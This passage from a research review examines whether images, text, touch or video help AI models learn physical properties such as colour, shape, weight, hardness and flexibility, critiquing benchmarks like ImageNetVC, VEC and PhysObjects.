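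The original test may also have too many pairs with the same right answer. BERT scored 34.8% on it and a version of BERT trained on captions scored 66.1%, which add up to about 100%. This would happen if about two thirds of the pairs had the same right answer, and one model nearly always gave that answer while the other nearly always gave the opposite. Always giving the more common answer would then score about 65%, so VaLM's 62% with eight pictures may not reflect any knowledge of sizes. Its 85% with four pictures is too high for that explanation and may be a real effect of the pictures, but the result needs to be repeated with questions that ask about size in both directions.

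### ImageNetVC

Xia, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran cleaner controls in *ImageNetVC*. They first built a dataset from photographs in ImageNet's thousand categories. Trained workers looked at 50 photographs of a category, found a visible feature the objects shared, and wrote a question about it if it also matched their everyday knowledge. One question is about the colour of a Samoyed's body, which is white. Three people checked every question. The final set has 4,076 questions about colour, shape, material, parts and other properties such as length and habitat. Many concern one part of an object, such as the tip of a flamingo's beak, which is black.

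The picture tests used BLIP-2, a vision-language model built on a text-only model whose parameters never change. A small trained network turns each picture into vectors that go in front of the question. The pictures came from Google Image Search or from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. In the "ranked" condition, CLIP chose the ten pictures from both sources that best matched the question. The table shows zero-shot accuracy except in the last row, where the text-only model OPT had five worked examples in the prompt and no pictures.

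| | Colour | Material | Shape | Average of all five kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 25.8% | 40.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% |
| BLIP-2 on OPT, no picture | 26.4% | 40.5% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| BLIP-2, random pictures | 20.1% | 42.0% | 38.9% | 40.9% |
| BLIP-2, searched pictures | 44.2% | 60.2% | 40.5% | 49.8% |
| BLIP-2, generated pictures | 43.2% | 59.2% | 39.5% | 49.4% |
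| BLIP-2, ranked pictures | 44.7% | 61.9% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| OPT, five worked examples | 33.4% | 58.7% | 49.7% | 50.4% |

Without a picture, BLIP-2 did about as well as OPT on its own, so removing the pictures didn't damage the model the way it damaged VaLM. Random pictures lowered its colour score. Relevant pictures added about 18 points on colour and 21 on material, gains far too large to be chance with more than 400 questions on each. This is the best evidence that supplying pictures at the time of use can improve a model's scores.

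But five worked examples in the prompt raised OPT's average almost exactly as much as the pictures did. The examples didn't give the materials of the other objects, so OPT must have learned many of them from text without using that knowledge in its zero-shot answers. On material, the examples produced most of the gain that the pictures did, so the pictures may have worked partly by drawing out knowledge that OPT already had. On colour, the examples raised OPT to only 33%, against 45% for BLIP-2 with pictures. Colour therefore seems to be the main property on which the pictures add something the model didn't have.

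Generated pictures worked about as well as searched ones. The image generator can draw a white Samoyed only because it trained on pictures of Samoyeds, so here too the knowledge comes from a model's earlier training. Generated pictures are less useful for other tasks. They did not help on WINOVIZ, the test about ripe and rotten bananas. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* tested questions that already came with a picture, and adding a generated one lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average across 13 combinations of model and generator. In one comparison where both conditions had the same written hint, adding the picture lowered accuracy by 10.5 points.

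Larger text-only models did better on ImageNetVC than BLIP-2 did with pictures. LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, answered 64% of the colour questions correctly after five worked examples. The 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 67.1% with no examples and 75.8% with some, while people averaged 93.5%. BLIP, a much smaller vision-language model, averaged 72.4% with pictures. It scored higher than ChatGPT on colour (77.0% against 67.9%) but much lower on the parts of objects (71.5% against 87.5%).

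The workers wrote every ImageNetVC question by looking at photographs, so photographs are bound to help answer them. The questions can test whether a model can use a picture, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much pictures would help with questions written for other reasons, such as how to make a pillow from a trash bag.

### Two per cent or 61%

Before testing the larger models, Xia and colleagues compared their questions with those in ViComTe, which fits objects into sentence templates. They tried several templates for ViComTe's shape questions on GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. It got 2% right with "X is of shape Y" and 61% with "The shape of the X is Y".

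Random guessing among twelve shapes would be right about 8% of the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a score of 2%. With the bad template, the model probably gave nearly every object the same uncommon shape. With the good template, it may have scored higher because it mostly answered "round" and many of the objects were round. Neither score is much evidence of what GPT-Neo knows about shapes.

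VaLM's shape test uses this same list of objects, and "is of shape" is one of its templates. Wang and colleagues average over several templates, so a single bad one can't decide the result, but the average still depends on how many of them suit the model. VaLM's lead of about 12 points on shape is small compared with a 59-point spread between wordings. Z-LaVI, which blends a language model's answers with CLIP's, shows how much this can matter. It gained more than 11 points on ViComTe's shapes with the models described earlier, but lost five to nine on ImageNetVC's.

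Worked examples in the prompt also raised LLaMA's average colour score and made its scores vary less between wordings. A comparison between a model with pictures and one without is therefore more convincing if both have examples, because the examples make clear what kind of answer the tester wants. BLIP-2 and Z-LaVI did not support examples in the prompt, but MAGMA, which adds small trained layers to an unchanged text-only model, did. When Xia and colleagues gave examples to both MAGMA and its text-only model, MAGMA with pictures did better on all five kinds of ImageNetVC question.

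### Answers that don't come from the picture

Models that accept images can do well on visual tests without any images. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on visual benchmarks with the pictures removed. The models often described a picture that wasn't there and reasoned from the description, and they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. In every combination of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. A high score on questions with pictures is therefore weak evidence that the model used the pictures.

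The way an experimenter removes the pictures can change the score. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested a large Qwen model on 367 questions that people had designed to require a picture. The model got 20.7% right with only the surrounding text and 97.0% with the pictures. When the researchers replaced each picture with a label such as "[image 1]", it got 31.3%. The labels contained nothing about the pictures, so they probably made the model more willing to guess. The 97.0% is partly due to selection, because the researchers had dropped questions that the model couldn't answer with the pictures. But the gap between 31.3% and 97.0% shows that a current model can read an answer from a picture when the picture contains it.

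A stricter test is to show a model a picture that contradicts what it learned in training. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) used black-and-white outline drawings of things with a typical colour, such as apples and ants, and coloured in different amounts of each drawing. They asked five models and 173 people what colour the object was. When none of the drawing was coloured, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 named the object's usual colour 15% to 25% of the time. People never did, and neither did Claude Opus 4.6. None of the models made this mistake with plain shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual colour.

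When a fifth of the drawing was in the object's usual colour, all five models gave that colour for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white". Misjudging how much was coloured doesn't fully explain the models' answers. In one case, GPT-5 mini wrote that an object must be at least half red to count as red, described the apple as "predominantly white", and answered "red".

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in captions with a missing word. One picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption is "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". A model may fill in "volleyball", the likelier word without the picture. When four small models stuck to such wrong guesses, they usually agreed that soccer was visible in the picture, but they rejected the false statement that the women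 were playing volleyball in only 16% to 30% of these cases. Fang and colleagues note that the effect is harder to find in stronger models.

### When the picture overrides the memory

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five vision-language models with 3 to 10 billion parameters what colour each object usually is. The models answered 92% to 96% of the questions correctly when shown a normal picture, but only 18% to 56% when shown a recoloured one, because they often reported the colour in the picture. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested two models on sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the", which both completed with "moon" when given only the text. When also given a picture that suggested another ending,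 they chose the usual ending only about a quarter of the time.

Lietzow and colleagues looked for the attention heads, the parallel attention calculations in each layer, that most affect the models' answers. They used cases where a model answered correctly both about the strawberry in the picture and about strawberries in general. When they switched off the 2.5% to 4.8% of heads they found especially important, the model answered the general question with the colour in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases. Its answers about the colour in the picture changed in less than 8% of cases. So these models answer from the picture by default, and need a few specific heads to answer from memory instead.

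The two sets of results are compatible. A picture of a blue strawberry shows a colour that conflicts with the remembered one, and these small models usually answer with the colour in the picture. An uncoloured drawing shows no colour, so the models answer from memory. Both can happen when a system retrieves pictures. If a search returns green bananas, the model may drop a correct answer it already had. If the picture doesn't show the property in question, the model may answer correctly from memory, and researchers would then wrongly credit the picture.

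A picture that shows nothing useful can also stop a model from answering. Wu and colleagues gave commercial models photographs of the right species that didn't show the feature in question. The models often replied that they didn't know, and they scored much lower than with no photograph. The overall effect of pictures is therefore hard to judge from a single average, which combines cases where the picture helped, hurt or made no difference.

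Colour suits these experiments because it is easy to repaint a strawberry in an image and see whether the answer changes. A similar test for PIQA's pillow question would need a picture of a trash bag as stiff as a tin can. It is unclear what such a picture should look like, since a stiff bag moulded into folds could look just like a soft one.

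## Which physical properties a picture can show

People can tell a stiff bag from a soft one by squeezing them, even when the two look the same. Some researchers therefore doubt that text and pictures are enough for a model to learn properties such as weight, hardness and flexibility. They think it also needs touch and action, or at least data that records them.

### The case for touch and action

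According to the theory of grounded cognition, people's concepts depend on what they have sensed and done. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, use flowers as an example. A model can learn from text that people like flowers, because writers use happy words around them. But a person's concept of a flower also ties together its scent, silky petals and appearance. These sensory features connect flowers to other objects in ways that may not follow the patterns of words.

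Actions may be harder still to learn from text. Writers rarely describe the movements involved, and first-hand experience may matter more for understanding actions than for understanding colours. Damage to the motor cortex, which controls movement, makes it harder for people to process words for actions, but a machine might learn those words in another way.

Xu and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with people on ratings of about 4,400 words. In one set of ratings, 829 people rated features that don't involve a particular sense, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hand or foot. When asked about their own experience, the models replied that they have no body, so the researchers asked how much people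 experience each thing.

The table counts the features on which a model agreed with individual people at least about as well as people agreed with one another.

| | Other features | Senses | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

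*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports median correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. For GPT-3.5, the median was 0.35 on senses and actions and 0.64 on the other features. For GPT-4, the medians were 0.57 and 0.77.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's much more strongly than GPT-3.5's did, both for how easy things are to imagine (0.91 versus 0.26) and for sight (0.76 versus 0.27). In general, the more closely people's ratings of a feature followed their ratings of sight, the more GPT-4 improved on it. This relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings of touch also improved, so Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from images helps with related senses too.

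But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't make a controlled comparison, because OpenAI disclosed little about how they differ. GPT-3.5 also did so badly on sight that it had a lot of room to improve there. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4, which they take as a sign that good models still struggle with senses and actions. Because DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, its result also suggests that GPT-4 could have improved without images.

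The ratings are a loose test of physical knowledge. A rating records, for example, how much people experience a brick by touch, and a model could answer that correctly without knowing that bricks are rough. Xu and colleagues also accept that enough text might eventually convey what people learn through several senses, but they argue that this is an inefficient way to learn.

### Ratings from newer models

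Newer models come closer to people. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, touch, taste and smell, and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, where two groups of people would reach about 0.87. Larger models did better. (The gap that gives the study its title was much wider, but it appeared when models freely listed properties of abstract words such as "justice".)

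Chlapanis and colleagues examined the internal vectors of two Gemma 3 models, whose ratings of sensory properties stayed far below the human level. They used sparse autoencoders, which break these vectors down into many simpler features that people can try to interpret. For most of the rated properties, including sensory ones, at least one of these features had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, and in some cases it matched those ratings better than the model's answers did. So part of the gap seems to arise when the model turns what it has learned into a number.

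Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and evaluated it on 1,572. The correlation between how the model and people grouped words by their ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. For touch alone, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

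Tuning gave GPT-4o-mini no sense of touch, and ratings of some words don't show how other things feel. The model therefore probably had much of the information already and learned to express it as a rating. Its ratings for sight support this interpretation. Before tuning, their correlation with people's ratings was −0.08, and a model that accepts images is unlikely to have known so little about what people can see.

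Another copy, tuned only on Dutch ratings of the senses, also improved on English ratings of actions, with its correlation rising from 0.11 to 0.35. A copy tuned on questions and answers gained much less. These results suggest that a low correlation on such ratings is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but they can't show how much of the knowledge came from text, because GPT-4o-mini accepts images.

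### Weight, temperature and hardness

*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more direct test, VEC, which asks, for example, which of two objects is heavier. It covers five visual properties and three "embodied" ones, which people learn by interacting with things. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%.

The weights come from 56 products, from a 12-gram red Lego brick to a 1.2-kilogram drill, and the two objects in a pair always differ by more than a pound. The temperatures of 22 things, such as ice and water vapour, and the hardness of 25 materials come from Wikipedia. Hardness is measured on the Mohs scale, which ranks materials by their ability to scratch one another.

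Li and colleagues scored each type of model differently. For the text-only OPT models, they compared the likelihoods of two sentences, such as "The water is colder than the frying oil" and the same sentence with "hotter", and took the more likely one as the model's answer. For CLIP's text encoder, they compared the vector for "a photo of a cold object" with the vectors for similar phrases about water and frying oil, and counted the closer one as colder. None of the models were given pictures during the test.

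| | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 175 billion | CLIP (larger version) | BLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 70.0% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| Shape | 57.3% | 65.7% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Material | 82.4% | 85.5% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| Size | 46.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| Height | 56.8% | 55.8% | 60.7% | 69.8% |
| Weight | 50.0% | 50.2% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Temperature | 54.5% | 59.8% | 65.9% | 75.0% |
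| Hardness | 46.2% | 57.3% | 69.6% | 56.9% |

(All three CLIP-type models that Li and colleagues tested have identical scores for colour and material, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.)

The results on weight seem to strongly support the idea that text isn't enough. A text-only model with 175 billion parameters scored at chance, while BLIP, with 138 million parameters, got 84% right. Li and colleagues conclude that large text-only models learn some visual properties but struggle with embodied ones.

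But OPT's score on weight is suspiciously steady. Li and colleagues tried at least four wordings, and the standard deviation between them was only 0.24 points. If OPT had been guessing on 654 questions, its scores would have differed by about two points from one wording to the next:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 654) = 0.020

The smallest OPT scored exactly 50% with every wording. This would happen if the two answers were equally common and the model nearly always chose the same adjective, perhaps because it is more frequent in text. A model with strong knowledge of weights should sometimes have chosen the other adjective when it was correct, so the score is weak evidence of ignorance. T5, another text-only model, judged weights well above chance in Shi's tests, even for pairs where the larger object was lighter.

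CLIP had an advantage because Li and colleagues report its score with whichever adjective worked best. For the smaller version of CLIP, "heavy" gave 65.2% on weight and "light-weight" gave 35.6%. On hardness, "soft" gave 59.4% and "hard" gave 44.0%. The two weight scores average 50.4%, which is about chance. A model that could distinguish heavy objects from light ones should have done well with both adjectives. This version of CLIP put the heavier object closer to "a heavy object" in most pairs, but it also put the heavier object closer to "a light-weight object" in most pairs.

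Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to ambiguous words. When they searched for pictures matching the prompts, "light-weight" returned light bulbs and pale colours, and "hard" mostly returned difficult study materials. That explanation is plausible, but choosing the adjective by its score on the test still inflates the result. If a model scores 65% with one adjective and 35% with the other, reporting only the better score makes the model seem to know the property, when it may have only a vague sense of which objects are bulky or mechanical.

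Pictures also show size, and larger things are usually heavier. BLIP did fairly well on both size and weight, but VEC has no pairs like Shi's beach ball and bowling ball, where the larger object is lighter, so it can't show whether a model judges weight separately from size. VEC also covers too few objects. Its 25 materials allow only 300 different pairs, so the 1,016 hardness questions must repeat pairs in other forms, and one mistake about a material can produce many errors.

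The temperature and hardness questions are also odd tests of what people learn by touch. Nobody learns the hardness of titanium by handling it, and the three volunteers who answered a sample of the hardness questions agreed only moderately. The answers to both sets of questions are in Wikipedia, which text-only models commonly train on, so the models' low scores can't mean that text lacks the facts.

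### Captions with and without their pictures

VEC includes a control that the studies of recent matched pairs lack. Li and colleagues trained three models of the same size from scratch on the same captions, and only CLIP was also trained on the pictures.

| | BERT | GPT-style model | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 53.2% | 51.3% | 67.2% |
| Material | 55.4% | 81.4% | 62.9% |
| Weight | 50.7% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
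| Temperature | 49.5% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Hardness | 50.9% | 50.0% | 62.2% |

The pictures seem to add 7 to 17 points on the three embodied properties and nothing on material, where the model trained on captions alone did much better. Both models trained on the same captions, so extra text can't explain CLIP's lead. The scoring method still might explain it, because only CLIP's answers came from comparing vectors with the best adjective. The GPT-style model's score on weight had a standard deviation of 0.05 points across wordings, so it too must have given nearly the same answer every time.

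Li and colleagues then tried to pass CLIP's knowledge to a text-only model. They trained a small OPT model on captions again, with an extra objective that made the vectors in its last layer resemble those of CLIP's text encoder. In this method, called distillation, one model learns to imitate another. The average on the three embodied properties rose from 52.6% to 56.0% with the larger CLIP as the teacher, and by 0.4 points with the smaller one.

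The paper compares the gain from distillation with the gain from making OPT 134 times larger, which raised the average by only 4.5 points. This makes distillation look more effective than it was, since size hardly helped on these questions. Distillation's largest gain was on weight, from 50.0% to 54.3%, but weight scores varied by about five points between wordings. The student model may have learned something from CLIP, but the gain is too small and inconsistent to show that pictures taught it how heavy things are.

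CLIP scored 18.5 points lower than the volunteers on a sample of 100 questions per property, although Li and colleagues describe CLIP and BLIP as having a human-level understanding of the embodied properties.

### Sweetness from a photograph

Much of the doubt about VEC comes from its reliance on prompts. Probing avoids prompts by training a simple classifier to predict a property from a model's vectors. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) applies this method to feature norms, which are lists of properties that people write down for a concept. For a rose, people might write that it is red, smells sweet and is a flower.

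People left out obvious features even here, listing teeth for tigers but not for cats. Oneata and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether each of 278 properties was common for each of 1,854 concepts. They trained one classifier per property and tested it on concepts it hadn't trained on. The score is the classifier's F1 minus the F1 expected from chance. F1 combines how many of the classifier's picks are right with how many of the right concepts it finds.

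| | Trained on | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Text | 49.8 |
| CLIP's image encoder | Images with captions | 48.4 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 |
| GloVe word vectors | Text | 39.1 |
| SigLIP before any training | Nothing | 15.4 |

An image encoder trained without any text did almost as well as a text-only language model. On another dataset, in which people rated 155 concepts on 65 aspects of experience such as brightness and pain, the text-only Gemma came closest to the human ratings.

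The image encoders did well even on taste, which photographs don't show, and they often beat the text-only models on properties that people learn mostly from reading. Oneata and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier can rely on categories. Nearly everything that "tastes sweet" is food, so a classifier that has learned to recognise food will get most of those concepts right. All the models they tested did better on properties whose examples belong mostly to one category.

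Blind people seem to infer the properties of animals from their kind in the same way, and the inference works equally well from words or pictures. This explains why text and images give similar scores, and why neither score shows that a model has learned the property itself. The errors fit this explanation too. The image encoders classified a tablecloth as having four legs, presumably because photographs of tablecloths usually include a table. All four models in Oneata and colleagues' examples, including Gemma, missed that a ski is made of wood.

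### Flexibility

To test whether a picture shows more than an object's category, a study needs to compare individual objects, ideally of the same kind. *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) compared the flexibility of individual objects using PhysObjects, a dataset based on photographs of real household objects. In about a fifth of the pairs sampled for comparison, both objects were from the same category. Workers looked at two objects and chose the one with more "deformability", meaning that it takes less force to change its shape without breaking it.

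The team used InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, and turned its yes/no answers into comparisons. They asked the model about each object o and computed

s(o) = P(yes) / P(no)

They then estimated the probability that people would rank the first object higher as s(o₁) / (s(o₁) + s(o₂)). For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2 for a sponge, and 0.1 and 0.5 for a key, then s is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for the sponge and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for the key. The estimated probability that people would call the sponge more deformable is 3 / (3 + 0.2), or about 94%.

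The table compares this model, before and after tuning on PhysObjects, with a language model that got only the objects' category names and some worked examples.

| | Commonest answer | Names only | Pictures, untuned | Pictures, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deformability | 46.5% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 93.0% |
| Fragility | 64.9% | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.6% |
| Weight | 42.2% | 73.3% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
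| Material | 37.1% | 73.9% | 67.1% | 84.6% |

Before tuning, pictures gave almost no advantage on deformability. All the deformability percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 43, which suggests the test had only 43 pairs. If so, the untuned model with pictures beat the names-only model by two pairs. Rewording the questions raised the untuned model's score from 67.4% to 76.7%, more than the gap between the two models. On weight and material, the names-only model did better than the untuned model with pictures.

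Tuning made a much larger difference, about 11 of the 43 pairs. It also raised the score on density, a property left out of the tuning data, from 54.2% to 70.3%. So photographs contain more information about flexibility than the untuned model could use, and a fairly small amount of labelled data was enough to teach the model to use more of it.

The 93% measures agreement with people's impressions, because the workers judged from the same photographs as the model and never touched the objects. If a rubber spoon looks wooden, the workers will call it stiff, and so will a well-tuned model. PhysObjects therefore can't show how often a picture misleads about flexibility. Gao and colleagues left out friction because it is hard to estimate without interacting with the object.

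The tuned model still helped with robot planning. GPT-4 planned tasks, such as putting the two lightest objects into the least deformable container, by querying the vision-language model about the objects in front of the robot. Over 51 planning problems, the plans were right 33% of the time with no pictures, 57% with the untuned model and 88% with the tuned one. Without pictures, a planner doesn't know which container is on the table, even if it knows a lot about containers in general.

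Flexibility should be easier to see in a video of someone squeezing the object. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work that learned physical properties from such interactions, including Physics 101, a 2016 collection of videos with measured properties. They chose photographs because interaction data is hard to collect for many kinds of object, so their results don't show how much motion would add.

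### Curvature

A photograph should show a curve, but a model must still detect it. In *ImageNetVC*, relevant pictures raised scores on colour and material by about 20 points but did not raise scores on shape. A 2026 study of a simpler task suggests where the information is lost.

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, tested models on computer-drawn pictures of two flat surfaces that meet in a fold. Random dots cover the surfaces, and because there is no shading or outline, the only clue to depth is how the dots change in size and shape. The task is to judge how steeply the surfaces slant and whether the fold is a ridge or a valley. People underestimate the slant, reporting on average about 56% of the true angle, but they identify ridges and valleys correctly about 86% of the time.

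Six families of open vision-language models did much worse. On the ridge-or-valley question, they were right about 50% of the time, which is chance. For the angle, they mostly gave one of a few round numbers, such as 0 or 45 degrees, whatever the picture showed. Neither explaining the clue in the prompt nor adding labelled examples helped.

The image encoders had the information, however. Zhang and colleagues probed the vision parts of four models and found that the vectors closely tracked the geometry of the surfaces. They conclude that the models fail to put what they have encoded into words. A tuning experiment supports this. Training a small Qwen model on 2,000 of these pictures cut its average error on the angle from 48 degrees to 5 and raised its accuracy on ridges and valleys from 50% to 96.8%, higher than people's.

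The tuned model was tested on more pictures of the same type, so it may have learned a method that works only for dotted surfaces. The untuned models may not fail on a photograph of a taco shell, because shading and the outline would show the curve, and they can recognise the shell. But if a model can't report a curve that its encoder has recorded, retrieving a picture of the curve may not help it, and a low score doesn't mean that the picture lacks the information.

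### Property by property

The table lists the evidence for each property. The percentages are comparable only within a study, because the tests differ in scoring and number of options. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies described here tested, though others may have. The columns for video and touch are nearly empty, and testing the case for touch and action would require evidence there.

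| | Text | Still pictures | Video | Touch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Good in large models: over 80% for GPT-3 and PaLM on single-colour objects | Clear gain in *ImageNetVC* | — | Doesn't apply |
| Material | Good: 85% for OPT in VEC | Clear gain in *ImageNetVC*, but worked examples gave most of it too | — | — |
| Shape and curvature | Weak: 66% for OPT in VEC | Mixed: 85% for BLIP in VEC, no gain in *ImageNetVC*, and chance on ridge or valley without tuning | — | Blind adults know animals' shapes well, perhaps partly through touch |
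| Size | Good for typical sizes: GPT-3 came within three points of people | Some: 76% for BLIP in VEC | — | — |
| Weight | Some: T5 beat chance, and category names gave 73% in PhysObjects | Some: 84% for BLIP in VEC, and 62% untuned or 80% tuned in PhysObjects | — | — |
| Flexibility | Weak: 63% from category names in PhysObjects | 67% untuned and 93% tuned, judged against people who saw only photographs | — | — |
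| Fragility | None found: 65% from category names, the same as always giving the commonest answer | 78% untuned and 95% tuned, judged in the same way | — | — |
| Hardness | Weak: 57% for OPT in VEC | Unclear: 57% for BLIP and 70% for CLIP with its best adjective | — | — |
| Temperature | Weak: 60% for OPT in VEC | Some: 75% for BLIP in VEC | One clip of ice being heated, in which CLIP rated later frames as hotter | — |
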